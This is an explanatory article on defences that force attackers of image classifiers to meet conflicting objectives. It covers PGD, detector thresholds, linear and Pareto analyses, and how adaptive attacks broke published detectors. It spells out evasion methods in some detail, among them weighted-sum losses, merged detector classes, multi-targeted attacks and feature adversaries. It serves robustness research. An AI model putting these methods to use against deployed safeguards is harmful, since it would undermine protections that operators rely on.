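# Defences against adversarial examples that impose conflicting objectives on attackers

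## What does it mean to give an attacker conflicting objectives?

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. The standard case is a photograph fed to an image classifier, a neural network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues slightly changed the pixel values of pictures that a leading network had labelled correctly. The network then mislabelled them, although they looked unchanged to a person. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and others have broken a large share of them.

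One family of defences requires the attacker to do something besides fool the classifier, such as get the changed image past a program that screens inputs for tampering. The designer chooses this second objective to conflict with the first, meaning that when the attacker has to meet both with a single perturbation of limited size, progress on either one makes the other harder to achieve.

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) sorts defences into proofs that no small perturbation can change a label, training methods that make the model more robust, and detectors that leave the model unchanged and flag suspicious inputs. Defences that impose conflicting objectives are mostly detectors, but some are methods that try to repair an image before classifying it.

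### The rules of the game

Let $x$ be the original image, written as a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation, so that the classifier receives $x' = x + \delta$. The perturbation counts as "small" if its size, measured by a norm, is at most $\epsilon$, the attacker's perturbation budget.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. A common budget is 8/255, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a value of 100 may then end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every value in the image may move that far at once. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and it lets the attacker choose between many small changes and a few big ones. A change can be within budget under one norm and well over it under the other. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small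 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, and moving each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 1 forbids that but allows the attacker to change one value from 0 to 1, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), no distance metric perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) go much further in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past an automated copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues therefore prefer a broader definition, under which any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake is an adversarial example. The small budget is best treated as a rule of the game that lets researchers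 say exactly whether an attack succeeded, though a real attacker may not respect it.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, that is, if $f(x') \neq y$, where $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the true label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label $t$, which is harder. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack.

What the attacker knows also matters. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and every part of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats this as the proper assumption and appeals to Kerckhoffs' principle, the old security rule that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence with that full knowledge. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini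 and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although the designers of almost all of them had already run their own adaptive attacks. So an adaptive attack in a paper shows little about the defence unless the attack is a good one.

### How the standard attack works

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest one. The logits for an input $x$ are written $z(x)$. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the true class, "cat", scores 5.1 and the runner-up, "dog", scores 3.2, the margin is 1.9. The attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

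To do that with calculus, the attacker needs a loss $L$, a smooth quantity that grows as the model gets the image more wrong. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label; losses built on the margin are the main alternative. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents the attack as a search that trades off two quantities, the loss and the size of the perturbation. Fixing the size in advance turns this into one constrained problem:

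$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to attack this problem. For an L-infinity budget, its update rule is

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the magnitude, so each value moves by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then puts the image back inside the budget and the valid pixel range. With a step of 2/255 and a gradient that stays positive, the pixel value of 100 from before goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would make it 110, so the projection clips it back to 108. With an L2 budget, the attacker scales the whole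 gradient to length one instead of taking signs, and shrinks $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it is longer than that. A targeted attack steps in the direction that lowers the loss for the label $t$.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation, because a neural network's loss has many local maxima. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at different points with very similar losses, which is a good reason to trust PGD when the attacker has a single objective. However, this result does not show that PGD is still reliable when a second objective changes the quantity the attacker has to optimise.

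### Adversarial training, detectors and how to count

The same paper set out the baseline against which people still compare other defences. Adversarial training fits the model's weights $\theta$ to the worst perturbation of each training image $x$, in place of the image itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In practice, defenders use PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then train the network on the resulting adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, and it kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks. Five years later, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) still called adversarial training the only empirical defence that had held up over time.

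A detector instead computes a score $g(x)$ for how suspicious an input looks and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\varphi$. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. A detection rate is uninformative without the false positive rate, the share of clean images wrongly rejected, because a detector that rejects everything catches every attack. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) therefore fixes the false positive rate first, at 5% for instance, and then reports the share of targeted attacks that both produce the chosen label and escape detection.

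Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system handles correctly under attack. With a detector in place, "correctly" needs a definition, and the choice can change the headline figure enormously. Take 1,000 test images with no attack. Suppose the detector rejects 50 of them (a false positive rate of 5%) and the classifier mislabels another 50, which leaves 900. Now an attacker goes to work on those 900:

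- For 300 images, the attacker finds a perturbation that passes the detector and gets a wrong label.
- For 400, some perturbations trigger a rejection, but none gets a wrong label past the detector.
- For the remaining 200, every perturbation within the budget passes and keeps the right label.

Tramèr counts an image as safe if the system labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version. By this definition, 600 of the 1,000 images are safe, or 60%. If only a correct label counts, robust accuracy is 20%. If every rejection counts as a success, including rejections of the 50 clean images that the detector should have accepted, the figure is 65%. All three figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Rejecting a photograph in an online album does little harm, but a self-driving car that rejects its camera image still has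 to act.

Measuring the gain also requires a baseline, the static model, which is the same classifier without the test-time defence. If the static model has 45% robust accuracy by itself, the detector in this example has added 15 percentage points, and the other 45 come from the classifier's training.

### Adding the second demand

With a detector in the way, the attacker must find a perturbation that satisfies

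$$\|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad g(x+\delta) \le \varphi$$

The perturbations that meet all of these conditions and keep the pixel values valid form the feasible set. The defence holds on an image only if this set is empty. Saying that the set is empty is a much stronger claim than saying that an attack found nothing in it, and much of the trouble with these defences comes from treating the two claims as the same.

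Bryniarski and colleagues explain why adding a detector changes the attacker's search. In the ordinary attack, the attacker maximises misclassification, and the only constraint is the perturbation budget. The budget has a simple shape, so if a step leaves it, clipping brings the image back. With a detector, the attacker must also evade detection, but only one of these two goals can be the objective. The other has to be a constraint, and no clipping rule returns an image to the nearest point that a neural network accepts.

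The common workaround is to fold everything into a weighted sum and run PGD on that:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L(x+\delta,\,y) - \lambda\, g(x+\delta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much importance the attacker gives to evading the detector. If it is too small, the detector catches the image, and if it is too large, the image evades the detector but keeps its correct label. A badly chosen weight can thus make an attack fail on an image even when the feasible set is not empty.

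### Why an extra demand is not yet a conflict

A further condition can never enlarge the feasible set, so it can't help the attacker, but it need not hurt much either. Suppose the attacker controls just two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and the classifier errs once $a$ exceeds 0.5. A detector that rejects the image unless $b$ exceeds 0.5 adds no real difficulty, because the attacker can set both numbers to 1. A detector that instead rejects the image whenever $a$ exceeds 0.7 does create a conflict, since raising $a$ makes the error more secure but also brings the image closer to rejection. The attacker can still succeed with any $a$ above 0.5 and up to 0.7. The feasible set becomes empty only when the detector's limit drops to 0.5 or below, and a limit that low may well reject clean images too.

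Real detectors have failed in much this way. One, called Artifacts, required an image's internal features to lie where those of natural images are dense, and the model's output to stay steady when parts of the network were randomly switched off. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested a slightly simplified version on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 10%. It caught 58.7% of adversarial images from attackers who ignored the detector. When the attack included a term for each requirement, the detection rate fell to 9.0% with one loss function and 0.9% with another, both below the 10% expected from flagging images at random. A single perturbation could usually cause misclassification and meet both requirements.

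A defence that only slows the attacker down is also easy to mistake for one that imposes conflicting objectives. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that if one defence takes a second to break and another takes ten, but attacks succeed equally often, the second is no more robust. Gradient masking can cause a similar mistake, because adversarial examples exist but the gradients lead the attack away from them. A complicated second test can easily mask gradients by accident, and PGD then fails just as it would if the defence worked.

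### Four designs

The most literal attempt to create a conflict applies two tests to the same input. Yu and colleagues observe that random noise rarely changes the label a classifier gives a natural image, but a few well-aimed gradient steps do. Their detector checks for both properties. An attacker can make an altered image resist noise by pushing it deep into the wrong class, but changing its label then takes many gradient steps, so it fails the second test. Yu and colleagues call the criteria "mutually exclusive", but they showed only that their own attack struggled to meet both, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented the detector soon afterwards. In a recent variant, Li and Shoukry predict the label twice from the same internal features and reject the image if the two labels differ. One prediction uses a distance that they describe as sensitive to many small changes, and the other uses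 a distance that responds to a few large ones.

Other defences require the attacker to preserve natural structure. In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) use a loss that needs no labels and measures whether differently cropped and recoloured copies of one picture yield similar features. Ordinary attacks disturb this agreement as a side effect, so the defence looks for a small correction that restores it and classifies the corrected image. An attacker who knows this can keep the agreement intact from the start, but that leaves less of the perturbation budget for producing the wrong label. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues call this a "lose-lose situation". *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) describes another repair method and tests it against an attacker who must also do well on the defender's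 auxiliary task.

Some defences plant the evidence they later look for. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, train deliberate weaknesses, or trapdoors, into the model and flag any input whose internal activations resemble those the trapdoors produce. They expect gradient searches to find the trapdoors because these are easier to find than the model's natural flaws. Their basic threat model is not fully white-box, since the attacker has no access to the detector. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, rely on class-specific evidence instead. Their network reconstructs the input from the features of the class it predicts, and the reconstruction must match the input and receive the same label. They hope that only an image that really looks like the target class can pass both tests, in which case the label is hardly a mistake. *Detecting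 and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) had already reported that many attacks produced images resembling the target class.

Finally, a defender can require one perturbation to fool several models or tasks at once. A change that misleads one model may not affect another, so the attacker has to divide a fixed perturbation budget among all of them. Mao and colleagues also use this argument, citing earlier work on networks that perform several tasks.

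| Design | What the attacker must achieve | Why designers expect a clash | Who makes the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests on one input | A wrong label that passes both tests | Changes that satisfy one test show up in the other | Yu and colleagues; Li and Shoukry |
| Preservation of natural structure | A wrong label while a label-free measure of structure stays normal | Keeping the structure intact uses up budget | Mao and colleagues |
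| Planted or class-specific evidence | A wrong label without the trapdoor's signature, or with convincing evidence for the wrong class | The easiest routes lead into the trap; convincing evidence changes what the picture shows | Shan and colleagues; Qin and colleagues |
| Several models or tasks to fool | An error on every one of them with a single perturbation | Each needs a different change, and all share one budget | Mao and colleagues, for tasks |

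## When do two demands on a perturbation really conflict?

All four kinds of defence rely on a conflict between the attacker's aims, but "conflict" can refer to three different claims. Only one of them, if true, would make an image safe.

### Three meanings of conflict

The weakest claim is that the demands share a limited budget, so using more of it on one leaves less for the other. Mao and colleagues rely on this argument. How much the demands share depends on the norm. Suppose the attacker must move 0.8 in one direction to change the label and 0.8 in a perpendicular direction to pass a detector. Under the L2 norm, the combined move has length $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.8^2} \approx 1.13$, which exceeds a budget of 1, although that budget would cover either move alone. Under the L-infinity norm, each pixel value has its own limit, so two demands that depend on different pixels do not compete.

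A second claim is that, at a particular image, the next small step towards one goal may be a step away from the other, because the direction that pushes the classifier towards an error also raises the detector's score. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) makes this claim for its detector, BEYOND, which compares an image with 50 altered copies of itself. For the image to pass, most of the copies must receive the same label as the image, and their internal features must resemble the image's. He and colleagues write that an attacker who pursues both goals will find the "gradients canceling each other out".

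The third claim is that the feasible set is empty: no perturbation within the budget meets every demand. Only this protects an image against every attack, including ones not yet devised. Li and Shoukry claim it for their pair of label predictions, under conditions on how much the network's internal features change and how far apart the classes lie.

Whether two gradients are opposed does not determine whether the feasible set is empty. In the earlier example of a detector that caps the number $a$ at 0.7, the gradients are exactly opposed everywhere, yet the attacker can succeed. The two moves of 0.8 are perpendicular, so neither hinders the other, but together they exceed the budget of 1, so the feasible set is empty.

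### A linear example

The simplest case that can be solved exactly treats both the classifier and the detector as linear near the image. Let $w$ be the direction, scaled to length one, in which the classifier's margin falls fastest. The attacker gets a wrong label once $w\cdot\delta$ exceeds $r$, the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Let $u$ be the direction of length one in which the detector's score rises fastest. The detector accepts the image as long as $u\cdot\delta \le t$, where $t$ is the room that the clean image has left before it reaches the rejection threshold. The attacker's problem is then

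$$\max_{\delta}\; w\cdot\delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad u\cdot\delta \le t, \;\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The attacker's best value now depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $u$. Without the detector, the attacker would use the whole budget along $w$ and reach $w\cdot\delta = \epsilon$. This raises the detector's score by $\epsilon\cos\theta$. If that increase is no more than $t$, the attacker can still reach $\epsilon$ with the detector in place.

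If $\epsilon\cos\theta$ exceeds $t$, the attacker has to hold back and does best by using up exactly the room available, so that $u\cdot\delta = t$. (For a clean image that the detector accepts, $t$ is never negative. The solution also needs $t \ge -\epsilon$, since otherwise no perturbation within the budget would pass.) To find the best value, split $w$ into a part along $u$ and a part along a perpendicular direction $v$ of length one:

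$$w = \cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v$$

A perturbation $\delta = t\,u + s\,v$ has length $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, so the budget allows $s$ to be as large as $\sqrt{\epsilon^2-t^2}$. Movement in any other direction would use up budget without bringing the error closer. The best value is therefore

$$w\cdot\delta = t\cos\theta + \sqrt{\epsilon^2-t^2}\,\sin\theta$$

The feasible set is empty exactly when this value does not exceed $r$.

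The table gives results for a budget of 1. Among clean images that the detector accepts, those with $t=0$ are the hardest for the attacker because they are already at the rejection threshold.

| Angle between $w$ and $u$ | Best value when $t = 0$ | Best value when $t = 0.2$ | Budget needed to reach 1 when $t = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.66 | 2.00 |
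| 10° | 0.17 | 0.37 | 5.76 |

Even at 60 degrees, the attacker loses only 13% of the reach. The loss becomes large only when the detector tracks the classifier's weakness very closely. Even at 10 degrees, slack equal to a fifth of the budget more than doubles the attacker's best value. A detector that rarely rejects clean images must leave most of them some slack, which the attacker can use.

In the same example, a poorly weighted attack can fall short of the best possible result. Suppose $t=0$ and the attacker maximises a weighted sum, $w\cdot\delta - \lambda\, u\cdot\delta$. The best weight is $\lambda = \cos\theta$, which removes from $w$ exactly the part that would alert the detector. With $\lambda = 1$ the attacker reaches only $\sin(\theta/2)$, which at 10 degrees is 0.09 when 0.17 is possible. The rest of the perturbation lowers the detector's score below the threshold, although meeting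 the threshold would have been enough. Bryniarski and colleagues use the term "perturbation waste" for attacks that satisfy one constraint with room to spare and still violate the other.

### Why an arbitrary second demand costs so little

A defender could keep adding randomly chosen demands until no perturbation satisfies them all, but this works very badly because images have so many dimensions.

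Suppose the attacker has to satisfy $k$ random linear equalities, each of the form $u_i\cdot\delta = 0$. This is stricter than a detector's threshold, which only limits movement in one direction. The permitted perturbations form a random subspace of dimension $d-k$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The best the attacker can do is to project $w$ onto that subspace and move along the result. Since $w$ has squared length 1, and on average a random subspace captures a share of it in proportion to its dimension, the projection has squared length of about $(d-k)/d$. The attacker therefore keeps about

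$$\sqrt{1-\frac{k}{d}}$$

of the original strength. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, 100 random constraints leave 0.98. To halve the attacker's strength, the defender would need about 2,300 of them. Matching the effect of one constraint placed at 10 degrees to $w$ would take nearly 3,000.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a precise version of this result for linear classifiers. If the attacker may move only within a random subspace of dimension $m$, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is, with high probability, about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. The approximation is good once $m$ reaches a few hundred. Setting $m = d-k$ gives the formula above. The paper also gives a more extreme example, in which an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as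 long, which may still be hard to see in a complex picture.

The scaling also holds surprisingly well for deep networks, even though they are not linear. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran PGD inside random subspaces against three networks, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet respectively. They drew a new subspace for every image and varied its dimension and the budget $\epsilon$. For the L2 norm, the attack's success rate depended almost entirely on $\epsilon\sqrt{\dim V/\dim X}$, where $V$ is the subspace and $X$ the full space of images. For the L-infinity norm, it depended on $\epsilon\,(\dim V/\dim X)$. By the L-infinity rule, freezing 100 random pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image leaves the attacker with 97% of the effective budget. In their ImageNet experiments, success dropped sharply only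 when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

All of this concerns random restrictions. Godfrey and colleagues point out that particular subspaces can suit the attacker much better than random ones, and a defender can likewise choose restrictions that suit the attacker much worse. The defender has to choose them deliberately to create a serious conflict, because a test unrelated to the classifier's weak directions will usually be nearly perpendicular to $w$. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02.

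### Where the linear picture fails

The first complication is that decision boundaries can be curved. Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are not too curved. They measured curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, at the point where that ball is smallest. When the attacker can use nearly all dimensions, this radius must be at least about five times the distance from the image to the boundary for the result to apply. The condition is much stricter when the attacker is restricted to a small subspace. They found that their estimates closely matched the leading networks of the time, which suggests that those networks had fairly flat boundaries around natural images.

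Their theorem covers only the classifier's boundary. The region that a detector accepts can be curved too, and then the gradient at the clean image may not show how much the detector restricts the attacker. For example, a detector with score $(w\cdot\delta)^2$ has zero gradient at the clean image, so it would appear harmless in a linear analysis. But if it rejects scores above 0.01, the attacker cannot use any perturbation with $|w\cdot\delta| > 0.1$. Other detectors have no useful gradient. BEYOND counts how many copies share the image's label, and a tiny step does not change that count unless a label flips. He and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a smooth loss when they attacked their own defence.

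Finally, the feasible set in the linear case is convex, so an attacker who makes steady progress will reach it if it is not empty. With deep networks, the set can consist of scattered pieces. Gradients at the starting image may point away from all of them, while an attack from another starting point may still reach one.

### What the measured gradients show

Bryniarski and colleagues report that the gradients of the classifier and the detector often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step toward fooling one undoes progress against the other. They still broke all four detectors they studied, which strongly suggests that opposed gradients mainly make adversarial examples harder to find.

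The most detailed angle measurements come from an appendix to *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025). Its detector combines two scores, one for inconsistencies between a network's layers and one for instability of its output. Yun and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of the terms an attacker would minimise, using 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 images that a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 had pushed into a wrong class. A cosine of −1 means the two aims are exactly opposed, 0 that they are perpendicular, and 1 that they coincide. In the notation of the linear example, this number is $-\cos\theta$.

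| Pair of aims | Median cosine, clean images | Median cosine, successful attacks | Share negative, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label and low layer score | −0.031 | −0.762 | 99.8% |
| Wrong label and low output score | −0.070 | 0.088 | 40.7% |
| Low layer score and low output score | 0.021 | −0.053 | 58.1% |

On the median clean image, the directions for getting a wrong label and for keeping the layer score low are thus almost perpendicular, at about 88 degrees, and by the linear formula the attacker would lose almost nothing. For a quarter of the clean images the cosine was below −0.236, much further from zero than chance would produce in 3,072 dimensions. But even at −0.236, an attacker with no slack keeps 97% of the reach.

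After the attack, the median angle is about 40 degrees, at which the formula leaves 65%, though this figure is rough because the formula assumes an L2 budget and the experiment used an L-infinity one. So most of the opposition develops during the attack, and measurements at the clean image would have missed it. The change in angle also makes it hard to attack with a fixed weight. In the linear example with no slack and gradients scaled to length one, the ideal weight is $\cos\theta$, which would rise from 0.03 to 0.76 between the two medians. Bryniarski and colleagues had warned that sometimes no single weight works at both the start and the end of the search.

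An angle of 40 degrees at a successful adversarial example is also less of an obstacle for the attacker than it sounds. The image already has the wrong label, so the attacker does not need to raise the classification loss further. The attacker needs to lower the detector's score to the threshold before the label flips back, and a cosine at one point cannot show whether that is possible.

Yun and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the detector together, and the attack mostly succeeded. With the detector's false positive rate set to 5%, robust accuracy was between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the weight. This is the share of images, among those the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, for which the label stayed correct or the detector rejected the image. The attack therefore found a feasible perturbation for more than three quarters of these images, even though the layer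 score's gradient opposed the classifier's on almost every successful PGD example. The experiment does not show whether feasible perturbations existed for the rest.

For BEYOND's two tests, He and colleagues instead report a "gradient cancel ratio" of roughly 48% to 56% across a range of budgets, which they take as evidence of conflict. Their accompanying picture leaves blank the pixels where the two gradients disagree. If the ratio is the share of such pixels, two unrelated gradients would score about 50%, so these results look much more like independence than opposition. The attacker could also concentrate on the other half of the pixels, where one change serves both aims.

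BEYOND's results under attack show that a conflict can be severe at one budget and weak at another. When He and colleagues tested it with the attack that Bryniarski and colleagues had designed for detectors, robust accuracy at a 5% false positive rate was 88.4% for a budget of 0.01 and 13.8% for 8/255, which is about three times as large. These figures count rejected attacks in the defence's favour. Accuracy is expected to fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and more. Any claim that a feasible set is empty is therefore a claim about a particular budget.

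### The Pareto frontier

A Pareto frontier describes this kind of trade-off. It is the set of outcomes at which the attacker cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. Here the objectives are to move the image towards a wrong label and to avoid the detector. The formula from the linear example gives such a frontier. As the attacker accepts a lower limit $t$ on the detector's score, the furthest they can move the image towards a wrong label falls.

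A frontier that slopes like this shows a trade-off, but it doesn't show that the attacker must fail. The attacker only needs to do well enough on each objective to get a wrong label and a score below the threshold. The defence holds only if the whole frontier falls short of the point where both requirements are met. Otherwise, the attack can succeed despite the trade-off.

An experiment on a deep network reveals only the outcomes that one optimiser reached, and these may fall short of the Pareto frontier. Mao and colleagues ran a 50-step attack on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, and varied the weight on their label-free measure of natural structure from 0 to 10. As the weight rose, the benefit of their repair method shrank, but so did the attack's success against the classifier. They concluded that the attacker does best with a weight of zero, which means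 ignoring the defence, and they reached the same conclusion with 500 steps. They describe the ideal attacker as first finding the Pareto frontier by optimising at each weight, but their experiment shows only how this particular attack traded one aim against the other. A better optimiser might have found perturbations that did well on both.

Even a perfect optimiser can miss such perturbations if it relies on weighted sums. Suppose three outcomes are possible, scored first for progress towards a wrong label and then for evasion: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The attacker needs at least 0.35 on both, so only the last outcome succeeds. Under a weight $\lambda$ on evasion, the three totals are 1, $\lambda$ and $0.4 + 0.4\lambda$. The successful outcome beats the first only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5 and the second only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.67, so no weight selects it. An experimenter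 could try every weight, solve each problem exactly and see only a trade-off between two failures, even though a successful perturbation exists. This cannot happen in the linear example, because the frontier bulges outwards and every point on it is optimal for some weight, but the frontier of a deep network need not have this shape.

The attack can also optimise the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that gives each class its own detector score and outputs the class with the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. An optimiser can do that by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the label unchanged, so the attack might fail even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

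## How do attackers search for an image that meets several demands?

Gradient descent improves one number at a time, so an attacker who faces several demands must either combine them into one number or choose at each step which demand to work on.

### Adding the demands together

Early attacks already had two aims, because they looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner combined the two in a weighted sum:

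$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| + c\cdot h(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The function $h$ measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label $t$. The version they found most effective was

$$h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

If the target "dog" has a logit of 3.2 and "cat" leads with 5.1, then $h$ is the difference, 1.9. It falls to zero when the "dog" logit equals the "cat" logit and stays at zero if "dog" rises further, so the attacker gains nothing from making the classifier more confident in "dog" after that.

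They used a separate binary search to choose the weight $c$, trying a smaller weight after each success and a larger one after each failure. They tried 20 weights and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each. On handwritten digits, weights below 0.1 rarely produced the target label. Weights above 1 always did, but the perturbations were larger than necessary.

Too large a weight does harm because the first steps then reduce $h$ as fast as possible, almost regardless of the perturbation's size. Whether a weight is too large depends on how steep $h$ is, which can change enormously during a single attack. Some versions of $h$ used the classifier's output probabilities instead of its logits. Near the original image, the probability of the target label is close to zero and barely changes, and one such version had a gradient of about $2^{-20}$ there. At the closest adversarial example, the gradient was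 about $2^{-1}$, roughly half a million times as large. A weight big enough to start the search was therefore far too big by the end. Logits change almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example, so one weight can work throughout.

The same problem arises when the second term is a detector's score, because that score dominates the sum if its gradient grows much faster than the classifier's.

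Even an exhaustive search over weights can miss a solution, as in the earlier example with outcomes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). On a graph with one objective on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it reaches the last available outcome. Changing the weight tilts the line, but at every tilt it passes any point in a dent of the frontier before it reaches the last outcome. Bryniarski and colleagues also note that the weighted sum is guaranteed to be correct only for convex functions, and that the loss of a deep network is not convex.

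An attacker who maximises the lower of the two scores avoids this problem. This attacker prefers the outcome (0.4, 0.4), whose lower score is 0.4, to the other two, whose lower scores are 0.

### Turning two demands into one

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did something close to this when they attacked a detector by Zhitao Gong and colleagues. The detector was a second neural network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones, and on handwritten digits it caught 98% of attacks that were not designed to evade it.

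Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with one additional class, "adversarial". If $D(x)$ is the detector's logit, positive when it flags the image, the extra class gets the score

$$\big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j z_j(x)$$

Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 8. A detector logit of 0.5 gives the extra "adversarial" class a score of 12, so the merged classifier labels the image adversarial. A detector logit of −0.5 gives that class a score of 4, so the ordinary label stands. An attack succeeds only if the target label outscores every other class, including "adversarial". Since $h$ compares the target with its highest-scoring rival, each step of the attack works against whichever class is currently that rival.

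This attack succeeded on every digit. The average L2 length of the perturbation was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an attack on the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10, the detector increased the length by less than 5%. Carlini and Wagner chose the formula so that the merged scores would change almost linearly, for the same reason they preferred logits to probabilities. They broke all ten detectors they studied and warn that using the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look much more robust than it is.

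### Choosing a target that does not waste effort

An untargeted attack can waste much of its budget when each class has its own detector. In a 2020 defence by Yin and colleagues, a classifier assigned a label and the detector for that label had to accept the image. The designers' own attack first produced a wrong label, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. It could therefore raise the "truck" detector's score while the classifier labelled the image "dog", which did not help the attacker.

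Tramèr and colleagues used a multi-targeted attack, which tries one wrong label at a time. They changed the image until the classifier slightly favoured that label, then raised the score of the matching detector. They ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong labels and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, and with rejected attacks counted in the defence's favour, the attack cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. For the version of the defence described earlier, which outputs the class with the highest detector score, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so Tramèr and colleagues thought a much stronger attack unlikely.

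A badly chosen target can also create a conflict that the defence does not impose. One detector for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. If an attacker pushes the partial transcript towards the current full transcript, the two parts of the loss work against each other, because the full transcript keeps changing during the attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed both transcripts towards their target sentence. They fooled the recogniser and the detector every time. The median size of the largest change to the sound wave rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

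### Copying the features of a clean image

A feature adversary is an image altered so that the network's internal representation of it matches that of a clean image from another class. The attacker picks a clean image $x_t$ of class $t$ and minimises

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $\Phi$ gives the values at some layer of the network. The clean image already has the desired label and, most likely, passes the detector. If the match is exact and the detector looks only at this layer or later ones, the altered image must get the same treatment. The two demands therefore no longer compete in the loss, although a full match may use more of the budget than the attacker needs.

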